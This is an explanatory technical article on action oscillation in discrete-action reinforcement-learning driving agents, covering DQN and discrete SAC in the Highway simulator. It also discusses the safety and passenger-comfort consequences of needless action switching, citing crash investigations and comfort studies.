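# Action oscillation in discrete-action deep reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

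## How a discrete-action driving agent works and what action oscillation is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers use this method to train driving agents in simulation, some of which choose from a short list of manoeuvres, such as changing lane or slowing down. Such an agent can learn to drive fast without crashing but still switch manoeuvres from one second to the next when nothing on the road has changed. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, call this fault action oscillation.

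### A car on a four-lane road

Chen and colleagues ran their driving experiments in the Highway simulator (highway-env), free software that the Farama Foundation maintains. In its default scene, the agent drives a car on a straight four-lane road with about fifty other vehicles. Once a second the agent receives the *state*, which here is a table of the positions and speeds of its own car and the vehicles near it. It then chooses one of five *actions*, and a second later it receives a *reward*, a single number. The defaults on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page give up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 metres per second, the full amount at 30), up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and −1 for a collision. A drive, or *episode*, lasts 40 seconds unless the car crashes first.

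The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole drive. The *return* from step $t$ onwards is the sum

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward ten decisions ahead keeps about 90% of its weight. At 0.8, a value that also occurs in driving research, it keeps about 11%.

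A *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The *Q-value* of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the agent is behind a slightly slower lorry, and staying in lane has a Q-value of 25.00 while moving left has a Q-value of 24.98. The difference between the best and second-best actions, 0.02, is the *action gap*. It is small because the agent can overtake a second later for almost the same return. The network only estimates these values, and an error of less than 0.1% is enough to reverse their order.

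### What the five actions do

The Farama Foundation's *Actions* page explains that the five actions change a target lane or a target speed, rather than turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, and that a separate controller moves the car towards the target. The details below follow from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*.

| Action | What changes | If the agent picks it again one second later |
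|---|---|---|
| LANE_LEFT | The target lane moves one to the left | The target moves one lane further, if that lane is within reach |
| LANE_RIGHT | The target lane moves one to the right | The same, to the right |
| FASTER | The target speed goes one step above the current speed (steps: 20, 25, 30 m/s) | Another step up, to 30 at most |
| SLOWER | The target speed goes one step below the current speed | Another step down, to 20 at least |
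| IDLE | Nothing | A manoeuvre already under way continues |

If the road rules an action out, as with LANE_LEFT in the leftmost lane, it counts as IDLE.

Two consecutive decisions can thus have different labels and still be part of one smooth movement. LANE_LEFT followed by IDLE is an ordinary lane change that the car starts in one second and finishes in the next. LANE_LEFT followed by LANE_LEFT may move the car across two lanes.

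The *decision interval* is one second by default. The simulator runs at 15 frames per second, and the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract* passes the agent's action to the controller only at the first of the 15 frames. The controller then recalculates steering and acceleration at every frame until the next decision. It sets the acceleration to $a = K_p(v_r - v)$, where $v$ is the current speed, $v_r$ is the target speed and $K_p$ is 1/0.6 per second. The Farama Foundation's *Control* page describes the steering calculation, in which the distance to the centre of the target lane determines a sideways speed, the sideways speed determines a heading, and the error in heading determines how far the front wheels turn.

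The speed formula shows that a needless switch between actions can make the car accelerate and brake hard. At 25 m/s, FASTER sets the target to 30 m/s and produces an initial acceleration of 5/0.6, or about 8.3 m/s². One second later the car is doing roughly 29 m/s. If the agent now picks SLOWER, the target drops back to 25 m/s and the controller brakes at nearly 7 m/s². Both changes are violent by the standards of ordinary driving, and the agent can order them even when the traffic hasn't moved relative to the car's lane.

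### DQN: one value for each action

The *deep Q-network* (DQN) comes from Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained it on seven video games. The network takes in the state and has one output for each action, its estimate of that action's Q-value. Training compares the estimate for the action the agent took with a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

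that is, the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The weights of the network then shift so as to shrink the squared difference. The examples come at random from a *replay memory* of past steps, because consecutive moments of a game (or a drive) resemble each other too closely to teach the network well.

During training the agent must also try actions that look bad. Mnih and colleagues had it take a random action with probability $\epsilon$, which they lowered from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. After training, an engineer can remove the random actions, which is called *greedy execution*. A DQN agent run this way always takes the same action in exactly the same state. But on a road the state never repeats exactly, and where the action gap is 0.02, a trivial change in the input can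 give a different action the highest Q-value. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports experiments in which the size of this gap was central to how well greedy policies performed when their values were approximate.

### Discrete SAC and its temperature

*Soft actor-critic* (SAC) trains an *actor*, which is the policy, alongside a *critic*, which estimates Q-values. It was designed for continuous controls. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) adapted it to a finite list of actions. In this version, the critic outputs one value per action, as in DQN, and the actor outputs a probability for each.

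The algorithm differs from DQN most in what it maximises. At each step it adds to the reward a bonus $\alpha\mathcal{H}$, where the entropy

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

measures how evenly the policy $\pi$ spreads its probability. For five actions it runs from 0, when the agent always does the same thing, to about 1.61, when all five are equally likely. The bonus keeps the agent exploring. The factor $\alpha$ is the *temperature*, and training pushes the policy towards probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$.

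In the example of the car behind the lorry, assume that the other three actions are clearly worse and that the values of the best two differ by 0.02. At a temperature of 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used to train SAC on their driving tasks, the better action gets a probability of about 55% and the runner-up 45%. If the agent draws its action from these probabilities every second, it will switch at about half of its decisions, even if the state does not change. At a temperature of 0.01, the split is 88% to 12% and the agent switches about a fifth of the time. The switching at 0.1 is not a failure of training, because the near-even split scores higher on the training objective than always taking the better action. The split earns an entropy bonus of about 0.07 per step, while taking the slightly worse action 45% of the time lowers the expected return by only about 0.009.

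Many versions of SAC learn the temperature instead of fixing it. The engineer sets a target entropy, and $\alpha$ rises when the policy's entropy is below the target and falls when it is above. Christodoulou set the target at 98% of the maximum entropy. With five actions, a policy at that level chooses its most likely action only about 31% of the time if the others are equally likely. That much randomness may be acceptable for exploring a video game, but it would be a serious concern in a car that samples its actions on the road.

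Researchers are still studying discrete SAC. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) implements it with one value per action and a learned temperature that starts at 0.2. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) traced the 2019 version's poor scores on Atari games mainly to the entropy bonus in the critic, which inflates the value of future states in which the agent can act at random. When they removed the bonus from the critic but kept it in the actor, scores rose substantially across 20 games. They did not measure action switching, but Chen and colleagues used the 2019 version as the baseline in their driving experiments, so its returns there may understate what discrete SAC can achieve.

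### The definition, and two pictures

Chen and colleagues define action oscillation as a trained agent selecting different actions in consecutive steps although the states differ only slightly. A car that brakes because a van has pulled out in front of it is not oscillating, because the state has changed significantly.

They give two examples of the fault. In the video game Pong, where the player slides a bat up and down to return a ball, a DQN agent that plays well often shakes its bat for no purpose. A car that has learned to overtake with SAC keeps switching between lane changes (left and right) and speed changes (faster and slower) as it drives along its lane.

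The definition doesn't specify how slight a difference in state has to be. The accompanying measure, the action oscillation ratio, avoids this problem by counting every change of action, including the necessary ones. It is also unclear whether states should be compared as a passenger sees them or as the network receives them. The Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* point out that a simple network treats a familiar scene as new if the table lists the same vehicles in a different order. The reordering changes the network's input but nothing the passenger can see. The passenger's view seems the right one for judging whether a car is fit to drive.

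Chen and colleagues study the action oscillation that remains after training, when the agent is supposed to be exploiting what it has learned. They set aside the erratic actions an agent takes during training because it has to explore, which a large separate literature tries to make smoother. With SAC, exploration and exploitation are harder to separate, because the finished policy keeps the randomness used for exploration unless the engineer switches to greedy execution.

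### Why total reward does not show it

Researchers usually judge an agent by its average return, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is why action oscillation has been neglected. The definition of the Q-value supports their explanation, because an agent that takes the second-best action once and then returns to its policy loses exactly the action gap in expected return. Oscillation occurs most easily in states where this gap is close to zero, and in those states taking the second-best action barely lowers the expected return.

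In the reward code that the Farama Foundation publishes for the Highway simulator's four-lane road, no term depends on the previous action, and the default reward for a lane change is 0. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s switches between the two rightmost lanes every second for the full 40 seconds without a collision. After the simulator rescales rewards to run from 0 to 1, the car receives 1 in the right-hand lane and about 0.98 in the next. Its undiscounted return is about 39.6, ignoring a small loss of forward speed in the turns, while a car that stays in the right-hand lane gets 40. Most passengers would find the first car's driving unacceptable, but its return is only about 1% lower, a difference that variation between training runs can easily hide.

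This is partly deliberate. According to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, the developers kept the reward simple, basing it mostly on speed and collisions, and hoped that sensible driving would emerge without a rule for every aspect of behaviour. Chen and colleagues changed the settings to deduct 0.1 for each lane change in their Lane Change task and 0.05 in their Merge task. Their other two driving tasks had no lane-change penalty, and none of the four had a reward term for alternating between FASTER and SLOWER.

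### Discrete switching and continuous jitter

Other driving agents set the steering angle and throttle as continuous numbers. The Highway simulator also supports this, with steering between −45 and 45 degrees and acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². These agents have a related fault called high-frequency jitter, in which the command fluctuates around a reasonable value many times a second. Each error is small, and an engineer can average successive commands or filter out the rapid changes, because a value between two steering angles is also a steering angle.

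A discrete-action agent has no action halfway between LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT. IDLE comes closest, but it lets the last lane change continue. Discrete switching is also slower than the jitter of a continuous controller. With one decision per second, a full cycle of left and right takes at least two seconds, which is long enough for the car to swerve, whereas faster switching might only make it shake. Methods and measurements for one problem do not automatically apply to the other, and Chen and colleagues left continuous policies to future work.

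Some recent driving agents fall in between. *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (Gao, Qu and Chen, 2025) describes an agent in the driving simulator CARLA that chooses only between left, right and staying in lane. A conventional feedback controller then follows a planned path to the chosen lane, much as in Highway. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete SAC to teach a car to escape from behind two slow vehicles. Its agent has nine actions, each combining an acceleration (−1, 0 or 1 m/s²) with a steering angle (3.6 degrees left, straight ahead or 3.6 degrees right). These actions set the steering angle directly instead of choosing a target lane, so a switch from left to right changes the steering command by 7.2 degrees in a single step.

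## When switching actions endangers people on the road

A needless switch between actions becomes dangerous when another road user is close, or when it uses up time the car needs to avoid a hazard. The car can undo most needless switches. For example, an agent that picks FASTER and then SLOWER on an empty motorway wastes energy and jolts its passengers without hurting anyone.

### Between two lanes

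A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, starts to cross the line once it has moved about 0.85 metres sideways, and it occupies part of both lanes until it has moved about 2.65 metres. In a normal lane change, the car straddles the line only once. If the agent chooses LANE_LEFT and, a second later, LANE_RIGHT, the car may turn back halfway and cross the line again. By then the driver behind may have moved up into the space in the old lane, and a driver in the new lane may have braked to make room. An agent that keeps alternating can hold the car near the line for several seconds.

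There is little direct evidence on abandoned lane changes, and the closest cases are single scenes. *RAPiD* (2026) compares two motion planners on difficult simulated roads. In one scene, a planner steered around an obstacle, then kept drifting into the oncoming lane and failed to return, which created a high risk of a head-on collision. The other planner returned to its own lane as soon as it had passed the obstacle. However, the first planner failed to change course, rather than changing it too often.

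*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) starts from a real crash on a two-lane rural road. After an oncoming pickup had passed, the automated car's planner commanded a sideways correction that took the car over the centreline and off the road, where it rolled over. The researchers had a video but no access to the planner, so they built a substitute that follows the centre of the lane and adds a sideways correction. It reproduced the excursion, leaving its safe corridor 0.4 seconds after the pickup passed. Although a single wrong correction isn't oscillation, the case suggests that one bad change of movement can be enough to cause a crash on a narrow road, and an agent that decides once a second might not reverse it in time.

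### Followers and neighbours

Under the Highway simulator's speed formula, an agent that picks SLOWER at 29 m/s completes most of a 4 m/s slowdown within a second. If the car behind holds its speed for 1.5 seconds, a plausible reaction time, it comes about 4 metres closer. A car following one second behind starts with a gap of 29 metres, so one needless slowdown is unlikely to cause a collision. The risk is greater for a driver who follows too closely, and for cars further back in a queue if each driver brakes harder than the one in front. After several needless slowdowns, a following driver may also take the next brake light less seriously.

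Other vehicles do run into the back of automated cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Uber's records of 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode from September 2016 to March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and 8 times in a sideswipe. These numbers aren't enough to tell whether erratic braking played a part without the causes, the distance driven and a comparable figure for human drivers.

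Drivers also predict what a neighbouring car will do from what it has just done. If a car starts to move left and then comes back, its neighbour may react to a manoeuvre that never happens. This argument is plausible, but simulation is a poor way to test it because the other cars in the Highway simulator follow fixed formulas, and an agent can't startle or confuse them as it might a person. A policy that switches actions constantly may therefore have fewer collisions in simulation than it would among human drivers.

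### Left or right of the obstacle

The clearest example of switching that ends in a crash comes from a mobile robot. In *SanD-Planner*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a planner by imitation to steer a robot through cluttered spaces. About eight times a second, the planner uses four recent depth images and the goal's position to generate a set of candidate paths. A separate routine scores each path on its clearance, its length and how close it ends to the goal, then picks the one with the best score.

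When a robot faces a pillar, passing on the left can be almost as good as passing on the right. The routine makes each choice independently of the last, so a small change in the images can reverse the choice, much as a DQN agent can reverse a lane choice when its action gap is small. Wang and colleagues illustrate an example in which the robot's planner alternated between the two sides as the robot approached, until it hit the obstacle.

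Wang and colleagues' remedy was to give the planner one more input, the heading of its previous plan. The success rate rose from 79% to 87% in one simulated scene and from 93% to 99% in another. The average failure rate across the two scenes fell by half, from 14% to 7%. They report that collisions were frequent near symmetrical obstacles without the extra input, but give no separate collision rate, so some failures may have had other causes.

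The size of the improvement may not carry over to a car that learned from rewards, but the car faces the same geometry. Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead and must move 2 metres to either side to clear it. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², this takes about 1.2 seconds, and the car will reach the obstacle in three seconds. If it takes two seconds to start left and return to the middle, it can move only 1.5 metres sideways in the remaining second, which is too little to clear the obstacle. It can still stop, but it must now brake at 5 m/s², whereas 1.7 m/s² would have been enough at the start. An agent with the Highway simulator's default actions couldn't stop, because SLOWER never sets a target speed below 20 m/s.

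A late decision can have the same result even if the car never alternates between actions. *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026) shows turning scenes in which three other planners respond too late and collide with an oncoming vehicle, while its own planner commits to a manoeuvre and gets through. The scenes are illustrative, and the delays may not have come from switching. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) shows a planner that keeps to the open side of the road each time it replans. Because this was tested on recorded drives, where the plans didn't affect the car's path, it is evidence that the planner is consistent but not that it reduces crashes.

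### Smoothed and unsmoothed steering in CARLA

*Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (Liang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured collisions and smoothness in the same policies. Its agents set continuous commands, so the fault it studied is jitter. Its method, Dual-Window Smoothing (DWS), has three parts.

The *execution window* holds each command for three steps. In the braking task described below, which the researchers logged at 25 steps per second, that is 0.12 seconds. The *value window* changes how the critic learns. A one-step target like DQN's assumes that the agent can choose a new command at the very next step. Since the execution window prevents this, the new target covers the whole window:

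$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 Q(s_{t+3}, u_{t+3})$$

where $u_{t+3}$ is the command at the start of the next window. The third part is a *regulariser*, a penalty during training on the squared difference between the policy's outputs in two consecutive states.

In the overtaking task, the car must pass two slower vehicles in a narrow lane. The agent controls only the steering, and a run ends when the car reaches the goal, hits something or leaves the lane. Every method used the same algorithm, HG-TD3, which lets a person correct the agent during training. The four comparison methods also aimed for smoother or more consistent control. The results below are for the hardest setting, in which the other vehicles move at 5 m/s. Lower figures in the last two columns mean smoother driving.

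| Method | Success | Collision | Left the lane | Steering fluctuation | Acceleration, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-TD3, unsmoothed | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.007 | 4.08 |
| L2C2 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.009 | 4.73 |
| SmODE | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 | 4.50 |
| ActionChunk | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.102 | 4.11 |
| LipsNet++ | 20% | 55% | 25% | 0.012 | 5.26 |
| DWS | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.001 | 1.20 |

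DWS also succeeded in every run at the five lower speeds, from 0 to 4 m/s. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 test runs per method and speed. If so, the true collision rate at 5 m/s could still be above 10%, even though no collisions occurred in the test. The success at lower speeds makes this less likely.

The task requires unusually smooth driving, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The lane is narrow, and a run ends as soon as the car strays too far over its edge, so a small wobble that might be harmless on a wide road counts as a complete failure.

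In the second task, emergency braking, the car approaches a crossing pedestrian at 60 km/h and the agent controls only the brake. All six methods avoided the pedestrian in every run. DWS roughly halved the jerk during braking, from 97.5 to 47.9 m/s³, and raised the average *time to collision*, the time left before impact if nothing changes, from 1.71 to 1.79 seconds. SmODE also reduced jerk slightly, to 94.0 m/s³, but it left a smaller safety margin, with a time to collision of 1.33 seconds.

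### When the car keeps to the wrong action

A car that never switches actions can be just as dangerous. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) examines a planner that learned to drive in CARLA by imitating a rule-based expert. The planner sometimes has to use the oncoming lane to get past roadworks. In four scenes where oncoming traffic blocked the way, the researchers turned the car by hand and recorded the planner's proposed speed. When the car was turned by around 10 to 15 degrees, the proposed speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the traffic.

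The expert pulled out only when the road was clear, and the training data contained only successful drives, so the network learned to treat the car's own angle as a sign that it could go. Once this planner has begun to pass an obstacle, it ignores the rest of the scene and doesn't change its decision, so it would score well on any count of needless switches.

*SafePlanner* (2026) describes a related fault in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The car could brake at 6 m/s², which should have stopped it within about 6.5 metres, before it hit the vehicle ahead. The software's path optimisation kept the car from braking that hard, and it crashed into the vehicle. Path optimisation involves more than smoothing, so the case shows only that a planning stage can keep a car from reacting as strongly as it needs to.

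### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's driving system detected and classified objects, predicted their paths and then planned the car's movement according to its designers' rules. It was not a reinforcement-learning agent, but the crash is relevant because one of those rules delayed braking to prevent needless reactions. The timeline comes from the system data that the NTSB published.

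| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | None |
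| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Delay ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | The operator takes the wheel |

The car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn, and hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not use her earlier movement to predict her path. It never recognised her as a pedestrian.

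Uber called the one-second delay *action suppression*. It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

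A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that the delay was only part of the problem, because a jerk limit that makes ordinary braking comfortable can take away most of the benefit of reacting at once. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the collision speed to under 30 km/h. Without the delay but with jerk still kept below 5 m/s³, the braking force would have built up so slowly that the car would have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h.

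Other failures contributed to the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving. When Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

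The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned movement may be technically reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms. It objected to the insufficient safeguards for this delay, especially the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, which may have helped prevent false alarms.

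In Tempe, the system's classification of the pedestrian oscillated, but its driving stayed steady until it was too late, so counting action changes would not have revealed the problem. If a discrete-action agent decides once a second, a rule that makes it repeat its previous action just once can create the same one-second delay, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 25 metres.

### How much of the safety gain comes from smoothness

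Liang and colleagues also tested the parts of DWS separately in the hardest overtaking setting. The car presumably left the lane in the runs that ended in neither success nor collision.

| Version | Success | Collision | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed baseline | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Execution window only | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Regulariser only | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Value window only | 65% | 10% | 25% |
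| Value window and regulariser | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The execution window and the regulariser both act directly on smoothness, and each reduced collisions when used alone. This is good evidence that jitter caused some of the baseline's crashes. But the value window, which improves the estimates the policy learns from and doesn't itself smooth the commands, reduced collisions more than any other single part. Used alone, it also lowered the 95th percentile of acceleration from 4.08 to 1.43. Better planning made the driving both safer and smoother, so a correlation between smoothness and safety doesn't prove that smoother driving caused the improvement in safety.

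Smoothness was also a poor guide to safety when Liang and colleagues compared whole methods. With the other vehicles at 4 m/s, the unsmoothed baseline's steering fluctuated less than that of any of the four rivals, but the baseline collided in every run. Caution can matter more than smoothness. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the lowest collision rate in simulation, 0.01%, in the baseline whose control fluctuated most. That baseline was also the slowest, and they call it over-conservative.

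The evidence supports only the claim that reducing needless action changes can prevent crashes where the car has little room, as in a narrow lane or in front of an obstacle that it could pass on either side. None of these experiments isolates the effect for an agent that chooses between lane changes and speed changes on a road with human drivers. Researchers would have to compare policies that drive at similar speeds, keep similar distances and differ only in the rule that limits switching. They would also have to include sudden hazards, because a rule that prevents needless switches can delay necessary ones.

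## How switching affects passengers' comfort and trust

Most needless switches don't cause a crash, but passengers still feel them. When an agent picks FASTER and then SLOWER, the seat pushes passengers forward and a second later the belt holds them back. When it alternates between LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT, they sway from side to side. Passengers settle against their seats during steady acceleration, but they have to brace again at each reversal, and someone who is reading can't see it coming.

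### Comfort limits for acceleration and jerk

De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues found in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (2023) that passengers' discomfort depends mainly on the peak acceleration and its direction. They seated 23 university staff and students, with their eyes closed, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. Each person felt 136 short pulses, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of up to 15 m/s³. Each pulse pushed one way and then equally hard the other, much as FASTER followed by SLOWER does. Participants rated their discomfort with a number after each pulse, and at the end matched the numbers to seven words ranging from "excellent" to "terrible".

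The table gives the highest peak acceleration, in m/s², that received each rating. The values are for smooth pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

| Rating | Forwards | Backwards, as in braking | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

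In De Winkel and colleagues' comfort ratings, the strongest accelerations were "terrible", and they suggest "so-so" as the limit of acceptable acceleration. With the Highway simulator's default controller, FASTER can produce about four times the acceleration at which "terrible" begins, and SLOWER a second later can produce about three and a half times.

Comfort limits are lowest for sideways motion. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* reports that sideways and rotational motion affected comfort more than speeding up and slowing down. A smooth change across a 3.5-metre lane takes nearly five seconds if the sideways acceleration is to stay below 0.98 m/s². A car that swings out and back within two seconds can move at most about 25 centimetres sideways without exceeding that limit. An agent that reverses its lane choice every second will therefore almost certainly make passengers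 uncomfortable if the car follows its commands closely.

The results for jerk are less clear. On average, an extra 10 m/s³ of jerk lowered discomfort by about half a point on the seven-point scale, while an extra 1 m/s² of forward acceleration raised it by 2.3 points. At a given peak acceleration, higher jerk means a shorter pulse, and some participants said the briefest pulses ended too soon to matter. Others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment also left out accelerations that begin abruptly and then persist, as in sudden braking. The Highway controller produces something close to this, because its acceleration jumps as soon as the target speed changes, so the result doesn't justify ignoring jerk.

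Older limits for jerk are much stricter and disagree with each other. De Winkel and colleagues cite a 1976 survey of public transport in which Hoberock thought jerk above 2.94 m/s³ unlikely to be acceptable and put the limit for steady acceleration between 1.08 and 1.47 m/s². In 2000, Förstberg found that half of passengers on Swedish trains were uncomfortable at a sideways jerk of only 0.6 m/s³. He filtered out rapid changes in the signal before measuring its peaks, which lowers the numbers. The international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 22179, allows deceleration of 3.5 to 5 m/s² and braking jerk of 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed, but gives no evidence for these values. Several sources give reasonable support for an acceleration limit of about 1 m/s², but any single limit for jerk is a matter of judgement. Test methods are still developing, and in 2026 the US standards institute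 NIST published a proposed test plan for braking comfort, *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues).

All these limits may be too generous for action oscillation. De Winkel and colleagues had participants rate one pulse at a time, with a pause after each, but an oscillating agent can keep reversing for minutes. Slow back-and-forth motion, between roughly 0.1 and 0.5 cycles per second, causes motion sickness if it goes on long enough. The two-second cycle of an agent that alternates at every decision is at the upper edge of this range. Participants in the experiment also said that not knowing when the next push would come was uncomfortable in itself. Seeing the road may help passengers anticipate braking for a red light, but not a switch that has no visible cause.

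### Experiments on hesitation and trust

Discomfort and distrust tend to occur together. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a study with about 30 participants, found a strong negative correlation between ratings of discomfort and trust during both of its drives. This doesn't show whether one causes the other or whether something else, such as a frightening manoeuvre, causes both. Motion alone may also lower trust somewhat. In *Bumpy Ride?* (2025), people using interactive displays in a vehicle rated their trust in it at 3.98 on average when it was moving and 4.35 when it stood still, although the researchers did not vary the driving style.

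Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, varied the car's driving style. Thirteen licensed drivers supervised an automated car in a simulator over the same route three times. The first drive was smooth. The other two, in random order, were an aggressive drive, in which the car hit a kerb, overshot corners and accelerated unchecked, and a hesitant one, in which it stopped for too long, crept forward and braked too early. After each drive, the participants filled in a standard questionnaire on trust in automation.

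Aggressive driving lowered trust significantly compared with the smooth drive, but hesitant driving did not (p = 0.77). The same pattern appeared in two other ratings:

| Change from the smooth drive | Aggressive | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | −1.42 | −0.50 |
| Discomfort | +1.85 | +0.27 |

With only 13 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. The participants also watched the drive on three screens, apparently without a moving platform, so they would have seen the early braking but not felt it. Li and colleagues cite a rise in the total time spent in long eye fixations, from 134 to 229 seconds, as a sign that hesitation did affect participants. But a car that keeps stopping takes longer to cover the same route, which leaves more time for long fixations, and the average fixation became shorter. The experiment is stronger evidence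 that dangerous driving destroys trust than that hesitation does not reduce it.

In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) accompanied 30 people on their first ride in a driverless car, in real traffic in Guangzhou. The company Pony.ai ran the service, and the rides lasted about 40 minutes. Participants spoke their thoughts aloud and rated their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes, explaining any change when they could. The researchers had no control over how the car drove.

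Trust fluctuated in 16 participants, rose in 11, fell in one and stayed constant in two. It rose most often because the car drove cautiously and smoothly, for example by keeping a safe distance and giving way to pedestrians. One rider was pleased that the car rarely braked sharply and made few large steering movements or lane changes. Trust fell mainly when the car did something unexpected. One rider called a lane change "very incomprehensible" and thought the car needed more training, and another lost trust because the car didn't slow down on a hill. Eleven riders described sudden braking, emergency steering or abrupt lane changes, though a few had expected such manoeuvres from a robotaxi and did not lose trust in it.

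These riders seem to have forgiven caution when they could see a reason for it. That may explain why hesitation did so little harm in the simulator, and it suggests that action oscillation would do more harm, because passengers would see no reason for a car on an open road to start a lane change, turn back and start again. Neither study isolated this behaviour. To do so, researchers would need to keep the route, average speed and following distance the same and vary only the number of reversals, preferably in a moving vehicle.

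### Complaints about braking for no reason

The largest body of field evidence concerns Tesla. On 16 February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla cars that braked unexpectedly while a driver assistance system was on. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2022), reported 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for data, it had 758 complaints.

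The investigation closed on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists a final count of 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports from the manufacturer, for 695,000 cars. That is about one manufacturer's report for every 27 cars, though some owners may have reported more than once. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Losing 10 mph in three seconds, the mildest case in that range, is an average deceleration of 1.5 m/s², which de Winkel and colleagues' participants would have rated "bad".

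NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries and closed the case without requiring any action from Tesla because the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected deceleration, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. These counts are a poor measure of how often the fault occurred, since complaints also rose whenever the fault was in the news. They do show that a fault can disturb thousands of drivers without appearing in crash statistics.

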